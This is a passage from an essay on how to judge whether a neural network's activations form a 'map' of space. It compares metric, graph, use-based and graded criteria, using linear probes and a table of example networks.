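Affine geometry corresponds most closely to what a linear probe detects. Affine transformations can stretch one direction more than another. Suppose a network represents 1 km as a distance of 1 from north to south but only 0.1 from east to west. Two towns 5 km apart from east to west then have activations 0.5 apart, closer than those of two towns 1 km apart from north to south. A linear probe undoes this stretch, so its success supports only the claim that positions can be read from the activations. It isn't a fourth level above or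 below the other three.

Interpreting a failed probe requires the same care. The table below compares the four positions on the three copies and on the earlier network with two frames. That network represents distance from A in some contexts and from E in others, and a single linear probe fails on it.

| Position | Scaled copy | Root copy | Bent copy | Network with two frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
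| Metric | A map | Not a map unless something converts the distances | Not a map in straight lines | Two maps but no common one |
| Graph | Enough to navigate | Enough to navigate | Enough if each town links only to its nearest | Enough within each context |
| Use | A map if later layers use the distances | A map if later layers use the ranking | A map if later layers use the links | A map if later layers can tell the contexts apart |
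| Graded | How far, which is nearer, what is next | Which is nearer, what is next | Which town is nearest | How far, within one context |

The network with two frames is consistent with the graph position. Warren describes a model by Tobias Meilinger in which people store a separate frame of reference for each view and remember how to get from one to the next, without combining the frames. On the metric position, the probe's failure shows only that the two frames don't share coordinates. The bent copy is also harder to classify than its entry suggests. Its distances along the road are nearly proportional to the true ones, so a supporter of the metric position who accepted distances along a surface would probably count it as a map.

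One objection to the graded position is that it makes the word "map" nearly useless. If keeping a few neighbours is enough, almost any trained network has a map of something, and readers will assume that its distances are correct. The philosopher Marco Facchin describes a similar muddle in which philosophers have made virtually every possible claim about "structural representation", and he blames the way they apply the term.

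A supporter can reply by stating the claim itself, with the score and the items it covers. In indoor scenes, for example, Duan and colleagues' raw tokens put about 72 per cent of pairs of distances in the right order. A reader then knows what to expect from the representation, whether or not anyone calls it a map. Trained networks almost never preserve any level perfectly, so a yes-or-no definition at any of the three levels would exclude nearly all of them, including networks that navigate well.
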